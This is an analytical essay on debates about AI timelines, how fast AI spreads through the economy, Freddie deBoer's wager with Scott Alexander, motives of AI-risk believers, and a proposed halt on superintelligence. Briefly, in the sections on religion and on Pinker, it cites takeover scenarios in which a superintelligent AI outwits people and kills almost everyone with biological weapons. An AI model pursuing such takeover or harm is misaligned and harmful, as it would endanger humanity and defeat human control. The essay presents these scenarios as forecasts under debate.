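Alexander gave a more general version of this objection in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. Normally, many people have to tinker with one level of technology before anyone gets the insights needed for the next. If each level takes more than a year to spread, nobody can make a century of progress in a year, however intelligent they are. He answered that humanity discovered more technology between 2025 and 2026 than in the century from 4100 to 4000 BC, so an enormous speedup must be possible in theory. That is true, but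 the speedup took six thousand years and a vastly larger population.

Alexander gives a 50% chance that within ten years of AGI, an AI with its own labs and factories could make a century of progress in one year. He gives a 25% chance that this takes more than fifty years or never happens.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten granted that physical resources are a constraint, but asked why more intelligence would ever stop helping, and whether the best level would be an average person's or Einstein's. The bottleneck argument doesn't need a best level, though. In the ten-year project above, extra intelligence never does any harm, but there is less and less left for it to speed up.

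The better reply is that much useful thinking needs no experiment. Mathematicians don't need laboratories, and programmers can often test their work in seconds. AI has improved fastest in these fields, and AI research is itself largely programming. But AI researchers have to train models to learn whether their ideas work, which takes a great deal of computing power. Alexander called this one of the biggest blank spots in his forecasts, because nobody has seen what happens when there is far more research talent than computing power to support it. He wrote that progress could "fizzle out completely" or "go vertical".

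### The difference between "can do" and "does do"

Alexander defines the diffusion gap as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He gave a 25% chance that it lasts less than three years and a 50% chance that it lasts less than ten. He compared AI to the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. He expects AI to spread faster because it can do the work of the IT department that a company would otherwise have to hire. Regulation is his main reason for expecting a longer gap, although he noted that regulation had delayed even Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, by only about five years.

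In the Astral Codex Ten comments, a skeptic challenged Alexander's forecast of a 25% chance of AGI by 2027. The skeptic argued that if Alexander meant it, employment in knowledge fields should be collapsing by the end of that year, and he should accept a bet at 3 to 1. Alexander would win $3,000 if the collapse happened and lose $1,000 if it didn't, which is a fair bet on something with a 25% chance.

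But the 25% was the chance of AI that *could* do the jobs, while the bet was about whether people still had them. AGI could arrive in December 2027 with every office worker still employed. One reader estimated the chance that AI would replace half of knowledge work by 2030 by multiplying the 1/4 chance of AGI by 2027 by the 1/4 chance of a diffusion gap under three years. That gives 1/16, or about 6%, so fair odds would be 15 to 1. Anyone who accepted 3 to 1 would lose $750 on average.

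Another commenter was "not sure that the odds actually multiply that way". They do so only if the two events are independent, which they probably aren't. If AI is improving faster, it might be able to manage its own adoption sooner. If AGI by 2027 raised the chance of a short gap to 50%, the combined probability would be 1/8. If it instead caught regulators and companies unprepared and lowered that chance to 10%, the combined probability would be 1/40. The multiplication also leaves out other routes to the same result, such as AGI in 2028 followed by a gap of under two years.

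As a fallback, the skeptic proposed betting on a 5% fall in knowledge jobs by the end of 2027, reasoning that losing half of them within ten years means losing about 5% a year. Someone pointed out that losing 5% a year adds up to only about 40% in ten years, and that the losses might come in bursts. Others doubted that jobs would disappear at all, since people found other work when computers took over most of the calculating that clerks once did. If AI multiplied total output by ten, the 10% of work left to humans would be as large as all work was before. A skeptic replied that 90% automation would then be a meaningless threshold and only 100% would matter.

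Readers described this gap in their own jobs. A tech lead wrote that some week-long tasks now took a one-hour meeting and two hours of supervised work by Claude, Anthropic's AI, although everyone now spent about a third of their time reviewing code. Another reader said their company had stopped hiring junior engineers but would probably keep the ones it had. A state employee said that nothing had changed in 18 months. A worker at a quasi-public body was limited to a government chatbot, but had just saved half an hour on a task by using Claude on a personal laptop.

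Another skeptic relied on the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know. If investors expected AI to upend everything soon, the prices of assets with no direct connection to AI should be moving too, and the skeptic saw no sign of it. One reply was that most of the benefit goes to AI's customers, which would explain why AI companies' shares are not worth even more. It doesn't explain why other prices haven't moved, since the customers include other companies, whose shares should rise if they are getting a bargain. But prices reflect only what investors believe, and investors can't profit from correctly predicting the end of the world.

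### DeBoer's wager

In February 2026 the essayist Freddie deBoer offered Alexander a $5,000 bet that the economy would still be "normal" on February 14, 2029. He set 17 conditions, and all of them had to hold for him to win. Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal" in each of the following ways* let people bet play money on each one. These were some of the prices on April 19, which serve as rough estimates of the chance that each condition will hold:

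| Condition | Price |
|---|---|
| No occupational category has lost half of its jobs | 71% |
| Labor productivity has grown by no more than 8% in any year, or 20% in three | 78% |
| Software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers have together lost no more than 45% of their jobs | 85% |
| GDP after inflation is no more than 30% lower or 35% higher than in February 2026 | 86% |
| The S&P 500 is no more than 60% lower or 225% higher | 87% |
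| Professional and business services have lost no more than 35% of their jobs | 87% |
| Unemployment is 18% or less | 89% |

Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* quotes Alexander's counteroffer. He said that his median date for AGI was in the early 2030s and that effects this profound might take a few more years. He added, "If you want to make the same bet for 2036, I'm game." He and deBoer therefore disagreed much less about 2029 than the challenge implied.

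On February 23, Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* had deBoer at 61%. All 17 of the bet's conditions must hold for him to win, so his odds can seem low even though the conditions are loose. If each condition independently had a 97% chance of holding, the chance that all of them held would be 0.97^17, or about 60%. If the only thing that could break any of them were a disaster that broke them all, his chance would be 97%.

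The conditions are partly correlated, because a depression that pushed unemployment to 18% would probably make the stock market crash too. Multiplying the 17 April prices as if they were independent gives about 8%. The joint price of 61% came from a different market two months earlier, but the gap is so wide that traders were probably assuming the conditions were strongly correlated. Part of the gap may also be because traders don't bother to push a play-money price from 89% to 99% when it won't pay out for three years.

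The economist Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, also gave deBoer about a 60% chance, but expected many or all of the thresholds to be crossed within six or eight years. He thought the condition about occupational categories was rash because a tiny category could easily lose half its jobs. A trader on Manifold suggested interpreters and translators as an example. DeBoer is much safer if he meant only the broad groups in the government's statistics. In *zeshen's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, zeshen sided with deBoer on everything except that condition, but expected AI to beat benchmarks faster than even the optimists predict.

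A trader called moozooh refused to bet because deBoer could win even if the world looked like the one Alexander expected. GDP could grow by 34% in three years, more than 10% a year, and still count as normal. Christiano's slow takeoff would add about 68% in three years, which would exceed the limit. DeBoer explained in a comment to Kling that he had struggled to find thresholds that a disaster unrelated to AI wouldn't trip. Unemployment had reached 15% only a few years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI. So deBoer might lose only because of a bad recession, and if he won, that would rule out only the most extreme forecasts for 2029.

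Alexander had his own, looser question on Manifold about whether US GDP, unemployment or productivity would visibly break from its trend by 2028 in a way that most economists attribute to AI. Accrue, a site that lists prediction markets, showed a 42% probability in June.

### Evidence from 2026

A rapid effect from AI should be easiest to see in software. A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan described the results in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* The bottleneck argument predicts this gap between coding and downloads, because people still have to decide what to build and check that it works, and users have limited time for new programs. A 30% rise in releases is still a big change for a technology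 this new.

Revenue has grown faster than skeptics expected. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, a forecaster recalled a prediction that the leading AI labs might earn $30 billion or $100 billion a year in ten years, and now expected this by 2028 or 2029. By Benjamin Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together were already earning at a rate of $100 billion a year in July 2026. This shows strong demand for AI, but revenue is a poor guide to how many jobs AI does.

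The forecasters Alexander trusts most have also become more alarmed. In June he wrote that he mostly deferred to the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and to Eli Lifland's later dates rather than Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier ones. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the whole team agreed that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Until then, the member who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The team also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

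Their main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab. This evidence is indirect, and events had already fallen behind the group's own scenario. But the estimate is more relevant to Yudkowsky's recursivity than any figure for jobs or GDP. A lab that uses AI to improve AI doesn't have to wait for customers or persuade a state agency's IT department, so its research could speed up a great deal while the economy outside still met all 17 of deBoer's conditions. Alexander expects something like this. In most of the futures he imagines, AI surpasses the top human geniuses before human-level AI has finished spreading through the economy.

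## Charges about motives, the treatment of skeptics and the change in opinion

Hardly any readers can check an estimate of how much AI speeds up research inside one lab, so most have to decide whose judgment to trust. Arguments about AI risk therefore often become arguments about the people who believe in it. Dissenters have charged that the belief works like a religion, that it flatters people who want to live in the most important time in history, that the community is an echo chamber, and that AI companies spread fear because it is profitable.

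The blog's commenters have also argued about when motives matter. In the comments on Slate Star Codex's *SSC Survey Results 2020* (2020), someone asked whether the economist Tyler Cowen, who co-writes Marginal Revolution, was simply biased against Senator Elizabeth Warren. Freddie deBoer, who later offered Alexander the $5,000 bet, replied that the answer was obvious because Cowen was a libertarian with funding from the Koch brothers. The commenter sty_silver thought it was a fallacy to dismiss people because of who funds them. Funding is "some Bayesian evidence", sty_silver wrote, but nobody needs to rely on it when they can read the arguments. DeBoer said he was describing Cowen's biases, not using them to prove him wrong.

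Both were right, and the same goes for AI. A motive can't make an argument false, but it is a reason to check a claim more carefully, especially one that readers would otherwise take on trust.

### Religion

In 2023 Alexander accused Cowen of treating uncertainty about AI as a reason to feel safe. Alexander himself put the chance of catastrophe at 33%. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten explained this number by calling him "a member of a sect". The commenter's theory was that Alexander would lose status within the sect if he gave a low number and look like a crackpot to everyone else if he gave one above 50%, so he picked something in between.

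Another reader answered that Alexander had set out his reasons across many earlier posts. The theory would also fit an estimate of 15% or 45% equally well, so his actual estimate is weak evidence for it. The evidence would be better if Alexander gave different odds to different audiences, or if people who lowered their odds lost their friends.

A commenter in the same thread directed the charge at the argument itself, comparing superintelligence to Anselm's ontological argument, which tries to prove that God exists from the definition of God. The commenter argued that if you define an AI as able to outwit anyone, of course it can take over, but "the conclusions are baked into the assumptions". The commenter added that people are far cleverer than dogs and still find them hard to fool, because nobody knows what it is like to be a dog.

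This is a fair complaint about anyone who *defines* superintelligence as unbeatable. It doesn't apply to the separate claim that people will build something much more capable than themselves, which is a prediction and can turn out wrong. The comparison with dogs is also weaker for a system trained on an enormous amount of human writing, since dogs have no writing to learn from.

### The most important time in history

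In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, deBoer blamed excitement about AI partly on dissatisfaction with modern life and partly on a natural tendency to "assume that we live in the most important time possible". He argued that our own era feels special because each of us experiences the world as its protagonist. He listed people who had expected a decisive break in history, including the Xhosa who caused a famine by slaughtering their cattle because a teenage girl had prophesied that this would drive out the British. His more recent example was the Human Genome Project, which was supposed to transform medicine and, in his view, mostly didn't.

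DeBoer expected believers to say that they are right where everyone else was wrong because they are smarter, and pointed out that earlier believers thought so too. He said that "easily the best bet that any human being can ever make" is that tomorrow will be more or less like today.

Unlike the sect theory, the long record of failed prophecies bears on whether the argument is true, because it is a reason to start out doubtful. How doubtful depends on whether you count years or people. Our species is about 300,000 years old, so if its most important moment is equally likely to fall in any year, the chance that it falls within a given 80-year lifetime is about 1 in 4,000. But a bit over 100 billion people have ever been born, and about 8 billion are alive now. If the moment is equally likely to fall in anyone's life, the people alive today have about a 7% chance of seeing it. Neither probability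 is low enough to outweigh good evidence about AI.

The psychological argument is weaker. People also felt like protagonists during the Cuban missile crisis, when the danger was real. DeBoer's bet on tomorrow would have proved right on almost every day of history, even the day before a catastrophe.

Believers also speculate about what skeptics feel. The political scientist Yascha Mounk thought that people were in denial if they called AI incompetent, a mere "stochastic parrot" (a machine that recombines text without understanding it) or economically overrated. DeBoer called this moral grandstanding and guessed that Mounk was angry because he had LLMs do most of his writing. Mounk strongly denied it, and deBoer added a note saying he believed him. The exchange clearly shows the trouble with guessing at motives, since a guess that seemed natural to deBoer was wrong.

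A commenter in the 2023 thread on Astral Codex Ten made a better complaint, which doesn't depend on guessing at anyone's fears. They accused a skeptic of playing "null hypothesis football" by treating the risk as zero until someone proves otherwise, when one could just as well treat AI as risky until someone proves it safe.

### An echo chamber

Another commenter in that thread granted that the blog's readers disagree, but said they do so "within a set of premises and language uses" that limits what anyone can say. To support this, a critic would have to name a premise that the community shares, outsiders reject, and the argument depends on.

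A commenter, evidently Cowen, called Alexander's post a "gross misrepresentation" and said it had left out several points: AI is coming anyway, China will build it if America doesn't, people can't make AI much safer until they see more of it, and some uncertainty is of the kind the economist Frank Knight described, where nobody can sensibly assign a probability. The commenter added that many arguments don't fit "the categories outlined in LessWrong posts".

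One reader asked whether probabilities weren't meant for exactly this kind of uncertainty. Another replied that probabilities work poorly when some smart people start from 20% and others from one in a million. So the community does share the premise that a reasonable person should be able to put a number on the chance of doom, but the case for AI risk doesn't depend on it. People can refuse to give a number and still think a danger is serious enough to act on, as they do with wars.

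Skeptics also complain about how believers respond to old objections. In a 2025 thread on Astral Codex Ten, one reader argued that a machine with an IQ of 200 would have no more political influence than the very clever people whom politicians already ignore. Someone replied that people had rehashed this objection many times, and then summarized the usual answers. Someone else wrote that MIRI types meet every point with "Actually we already had this argument and you lost".

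A third reader suggested that Yudkowsky has an unusually strong urge to make everything consistent and so assumes that any advanced mind would be equally coherent. This guess about his personality doesn't show that the assumption is wrong, but the assumption is worth disputing because an AI that doesn't consistently pursue one goal would be less likely to take over. Another commenter pointed out that two copies of a chess program will play against each other, so identical AIs might not cooperate either.

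These complaints appeared in Alexander's own comment section, where people also called him a member of a sect. The community's members do hear from people who reject its shared premises.

### Fear for profit

DeBoer, criticizing hype in general, wrote that calling AI epoch-making "feels like marketing copy for venture capitalists". The charge that AI companies stoke fear for their own benefit became more common in 2026, as the companies issued more dire warnings and suggested that everyone coordinate to slow down. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) described three versions. Companies might want to convince customers that anything able to kill everyone must be good at office work, to distract people from present harms such as plagiarism, or to secure rules that leave the technology in the hands of a few big companies.

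Alexander called all three "clearly false". He cited a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority.

He also listed people who had given up money or jobs. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI, although this could have cost him $2 million. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for work on deep learning, left Google in 2023 to warn about AI. Bengio also became an activist. LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. Alexander wrote that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, which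 is true of Hinton only after he left Google.

His evidence about company leaders goes back to 2013, when Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was discussing the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed yet. In 2017, while at OpenAI, Amodei hired an adviser named Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI labs to avoid an arms race. Hedley told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company would raise money and win. That would be an odd response if the warnings about AI were meant to make money.

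This is strong evidence that the companies did not invent the fear to sell AI. It doesn't rule out that sincere people also benefit from their fears, for example by supporting safety rules that their smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Lobbying records and internal documents would be better evidence about that than anything Amodei said in 2013. Even if the records were damning, they wouldn't make the academics' reasons for worrying any better or worse.

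In an earlier round of the expert survey, half of the respondents put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, was one of about 20,000 people invited to take part. He declined because he thought many questions took the "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If other skeptics did the same, the results overstate how worried researchers are.

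AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey explains that the organizers tested the questions by having people take it and say aloud what they thought the questions meant. The organizers also ask about several topics in more than one way because they have found that wording affects the answers. These steps help with confusing questions but don't correct for people who never respond. The survey is still good evidence against a corporate plot, since even a skewed sample contains hundreds of worried academics with nothing to sell.

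A supporter of slowing down AI made a similar accusation against the other side, writing on Astral Codex Ten that "the AI race" with China was a meme that a couple of venture capitalists were pushing to make people afraid of slowing down.

### How believers treat skeptics

The Deep Dish blogger, whose case against AI doom drew long replies from r/slatestarcodex, got a good reception. The replies that the blogger reprinted were about reinforcement learning and goals rather than the blogger's character, though the blogger chose which ones to reprint and may have left out the rude ones.

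In the 2023 argument about Cowen, a reader objected to a commenter's ban, writing that it "doesn't seem like a very fair ban" because another person had first likened the commenter to a parrot, and Alexander had let that person stay. If this account is right, the moderation was uneven. But the objection was about which insults Alexander tolerates. It isn't evidence that he bans people for being skeptical, and many skeptics in the same thread kept arguing.

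DeBoer complained of a more general "growing bad temper". Near the end of a careful post about embryo screening, Alexander had wondered whether people would still be growing old and getting type 2 diabetes in 2070. DeBoer was dismayed that someone so rigorous would casually raise this doubt without arguing for it. He said Alexander had taken "a few weird swipes" at him and seemed to be losing patience with disagreement, though he found Alexander far more composed than the AI fans on Reddit.

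DeBoer describes those fans as hoping that AI will make them rich and ruin people they dislike. They are a different group from people who fear that AI will kill everyone, so their anger is little evidence of how AI-risk believers treat skeptics. DeBoer was harsh too, writing that AI hype had apparently broken Mounk's brain.

### Alexander and Pinker

Alexander lost patience with Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who had dismissed AI doom in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. On September 20, 2026, Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous" and challenged him to a public debate. He accused Pinker of saying, or promoting others who said, that believers in AI risk are afraid only because they are male, that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy, and that they should be laughed out of the room.

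In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined a formal debate, calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool" because they reward zingers and the result depends on the audience. He apologized for any inadvertent offense, praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity, and said he had never publicly disagreed with him, let alone called him paranoid. But he stood by his claim that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", starting with the paperclip maximizer, and said that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. That distinction is valid, but a remark about believers' sex or lifestyles, if Pinker made or promoted one, would attack people.

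In October, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) agreed that live debates are bad for finding the truth. He joked that he had proposed one only because California law forbids challenging people to duels. He called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and said it would be satisfying to read it aloud to him on stage, asking "Really? *Really?*" after each sentence.

He also answered Pinker's arguments. Pinker objected to treating intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through people to an all-knowing AI. He argued that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can only learn about the world by observing it and experimenting.

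Alexander replied that he needed only the common-sense claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He recalled that in 2022 Pinker had doubted that larger models would stop making mistakes like failing to add one trophy to two. GPT-4 could do that addition, and an OpenAI model slightly more advanced than GPT-6 has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Alexander added that rats and primates that do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The same is true of successive AI models, since those that translate best also write the best sonnets.

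Alexander has the stronger argument about whether AI would keep improving. But even if its skills rise together, AI would still need experiments. Pinker's objection on that point is much the same as the bottleneck argument about drug trials and factories, and it is harder to dismiss.

Pinker replied at length in November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). The opening section, titled "Really? Really?", begins with the ending of *AI 2027* in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Pinker noted that Alexander, a co-author, had put the chance of human extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three, and that this made it likelier than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. He added that the authors' most likely year had been 2027, then about six weeks away, though he acknowledged that their median dates were later.

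The passage Pinker quoted sets the killing in mid-2030, so an uneventful 2027 would not refute it. The one in five is Alexander's estimate of the chance that the first AIs people can no longer stop would want to eliminate humanity, which is a narrower question than whether AI will kill everyone.

DeBoer could fairly cite Alexander's letter as an example of impatience. But Alexander's stated complaint was that Pinker had ridiculed believers, and Alexander still answered the arguments.

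### What surveys reveal about readers

Alexander has surveyed his readers many times, but the surveys don't provide comparable answers about AI risk over time. About 5,500 people responded to the 2017 survey, which included the question "How concerned are you about superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity?" (Slate Star Codex, *SSC Survey 2017 Results*, 2017). The commenter wfro was surprised by the "middling results on AI risk". The 2020 survey received 8,043 responses, but the main part of the questionnaire had no question about AI risk.

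Astral Codex Ten's *2022 ACX Survey Results* lists a more precise question, on the "percent chance that AI will destroy humanity before 2100". The survey drew 7,341 responses, but Alexander gave no average for this question when he announced the results in *ACX Survey Results 2022*. He didn't discuss AI risk in *ACX Survey Results 2024*, which had 5,981 respondents, or in his Astral Codex Ten comments on the 2025 survey. No 2026 reader survey or poll of r/slatestarcodex seems to supply the missing data.

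Alexander released the answers of about 7,000 respondents to the 2022 survey who agreed to share them. The questionnaire also asked whether they read the subreddit and how often they commented. If the public file includes those answers and the ones about AI risk, it could show whether subreddit users or frequent commenters are more skeptical than everyone else.

That would still describe only one year. It couldn't be compared with 2017, because a person who sees a 5% chance of extinction might be extremely concerned or hardly concerned. The 2016 persuasion experiment used yet another question, and many people answered it just after reading an essay about AI.

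The comments are not a reliable guide to what readers in general think. In 2017 only 45 of 5,335 survey respondents said they commented many times a week. On average, these frequent commenters were politically well to the right of the people who never commented, though nobody knows whether they also differed about AI.

### Whether a halt could work

Skeptics would plausibly have changed their objections as AI improved. Someone who once said that AI would never become dangerous might now say that nobody can stop it. The 2025 Astral Codex Ten discussion of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a good place to look for this change. The book, by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, calls for an international halt to work on superintelligence.

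Several readers objected to the halt. One called it "a completely obvious non-starter" and rejected the comparison with nuclear treaties, because the great powers built their arsenals first, then agreed to limits that left them able to destroy the world and kept other countries from catching up. A halt on superintelligence, this reader argued, would require them all to give up the most powerful technology before anyone had it. Another reader agreed, saying they would want America to build nuclear weapons as soon as possible if none existed, and wouldn't trust any other country's promise not to.

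Others expected countries to cheat on a treaty. One reader wrote that a nuclear test shakes the ground on the other side of the world, but a lot of AI progress comes from better algorithms, and nobody can monitor every programmer. This reader predicted that if a treaty regulated large data centers, America and China would both build hidden ones.

Supporters answered that inspectors wouldn't need to watch programmers, because a better algorithm is of little use without a large cluster of chips to run it on. Such a cluster needs a lot of electricity, whereas a warhead stored in a bunker uses none. A company that broke the treaty would also have to trust every employee to keep quiet about a crime.

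The skeptic's best answer was that models can be improved with little computing power. The skeptic said that year's reasoning models came mostly from further training of existing models, which took far less computing power than building them had. Limits on the largest training runs would miss that kind of progress, so the supporters' plan has to cover the use of existing chips as well as the construction of new data centers. This makes the plan much more intrusive than counting missiles.

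But the older doubts persisted. One reader in the same discussion insisted that computers never show initiative and only follow their software. Someone replied that the chess program Stockfish also follows its software and can beat Magnus Carlsen. Another reader argued that an AI couldn't become arbitrarily good at persuasion because it would have to practice on real people, which would be slow.

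The objection to a halt was not new either. The 2023 comment evidently by Cowen had already argued that AI was coming anyway and that China would not wait. The book under review proposes a treaty, so it is also no surprise that readers discussed treaties. The thread shows that both kinds of dissent existed in 2025, but not that one had replaced the other.

Some people who took the danger seriously still disagreed with each other about a halt. One reader was sympathetic to the argument that America can't disarm alone, but pointed out that a treaty could be desirable even if no one could get it signed. The reader also thought a treaty was possible, because if Xi Jinping came to believe that AI threatened everyone, agreeing to stop would be in his own interest.
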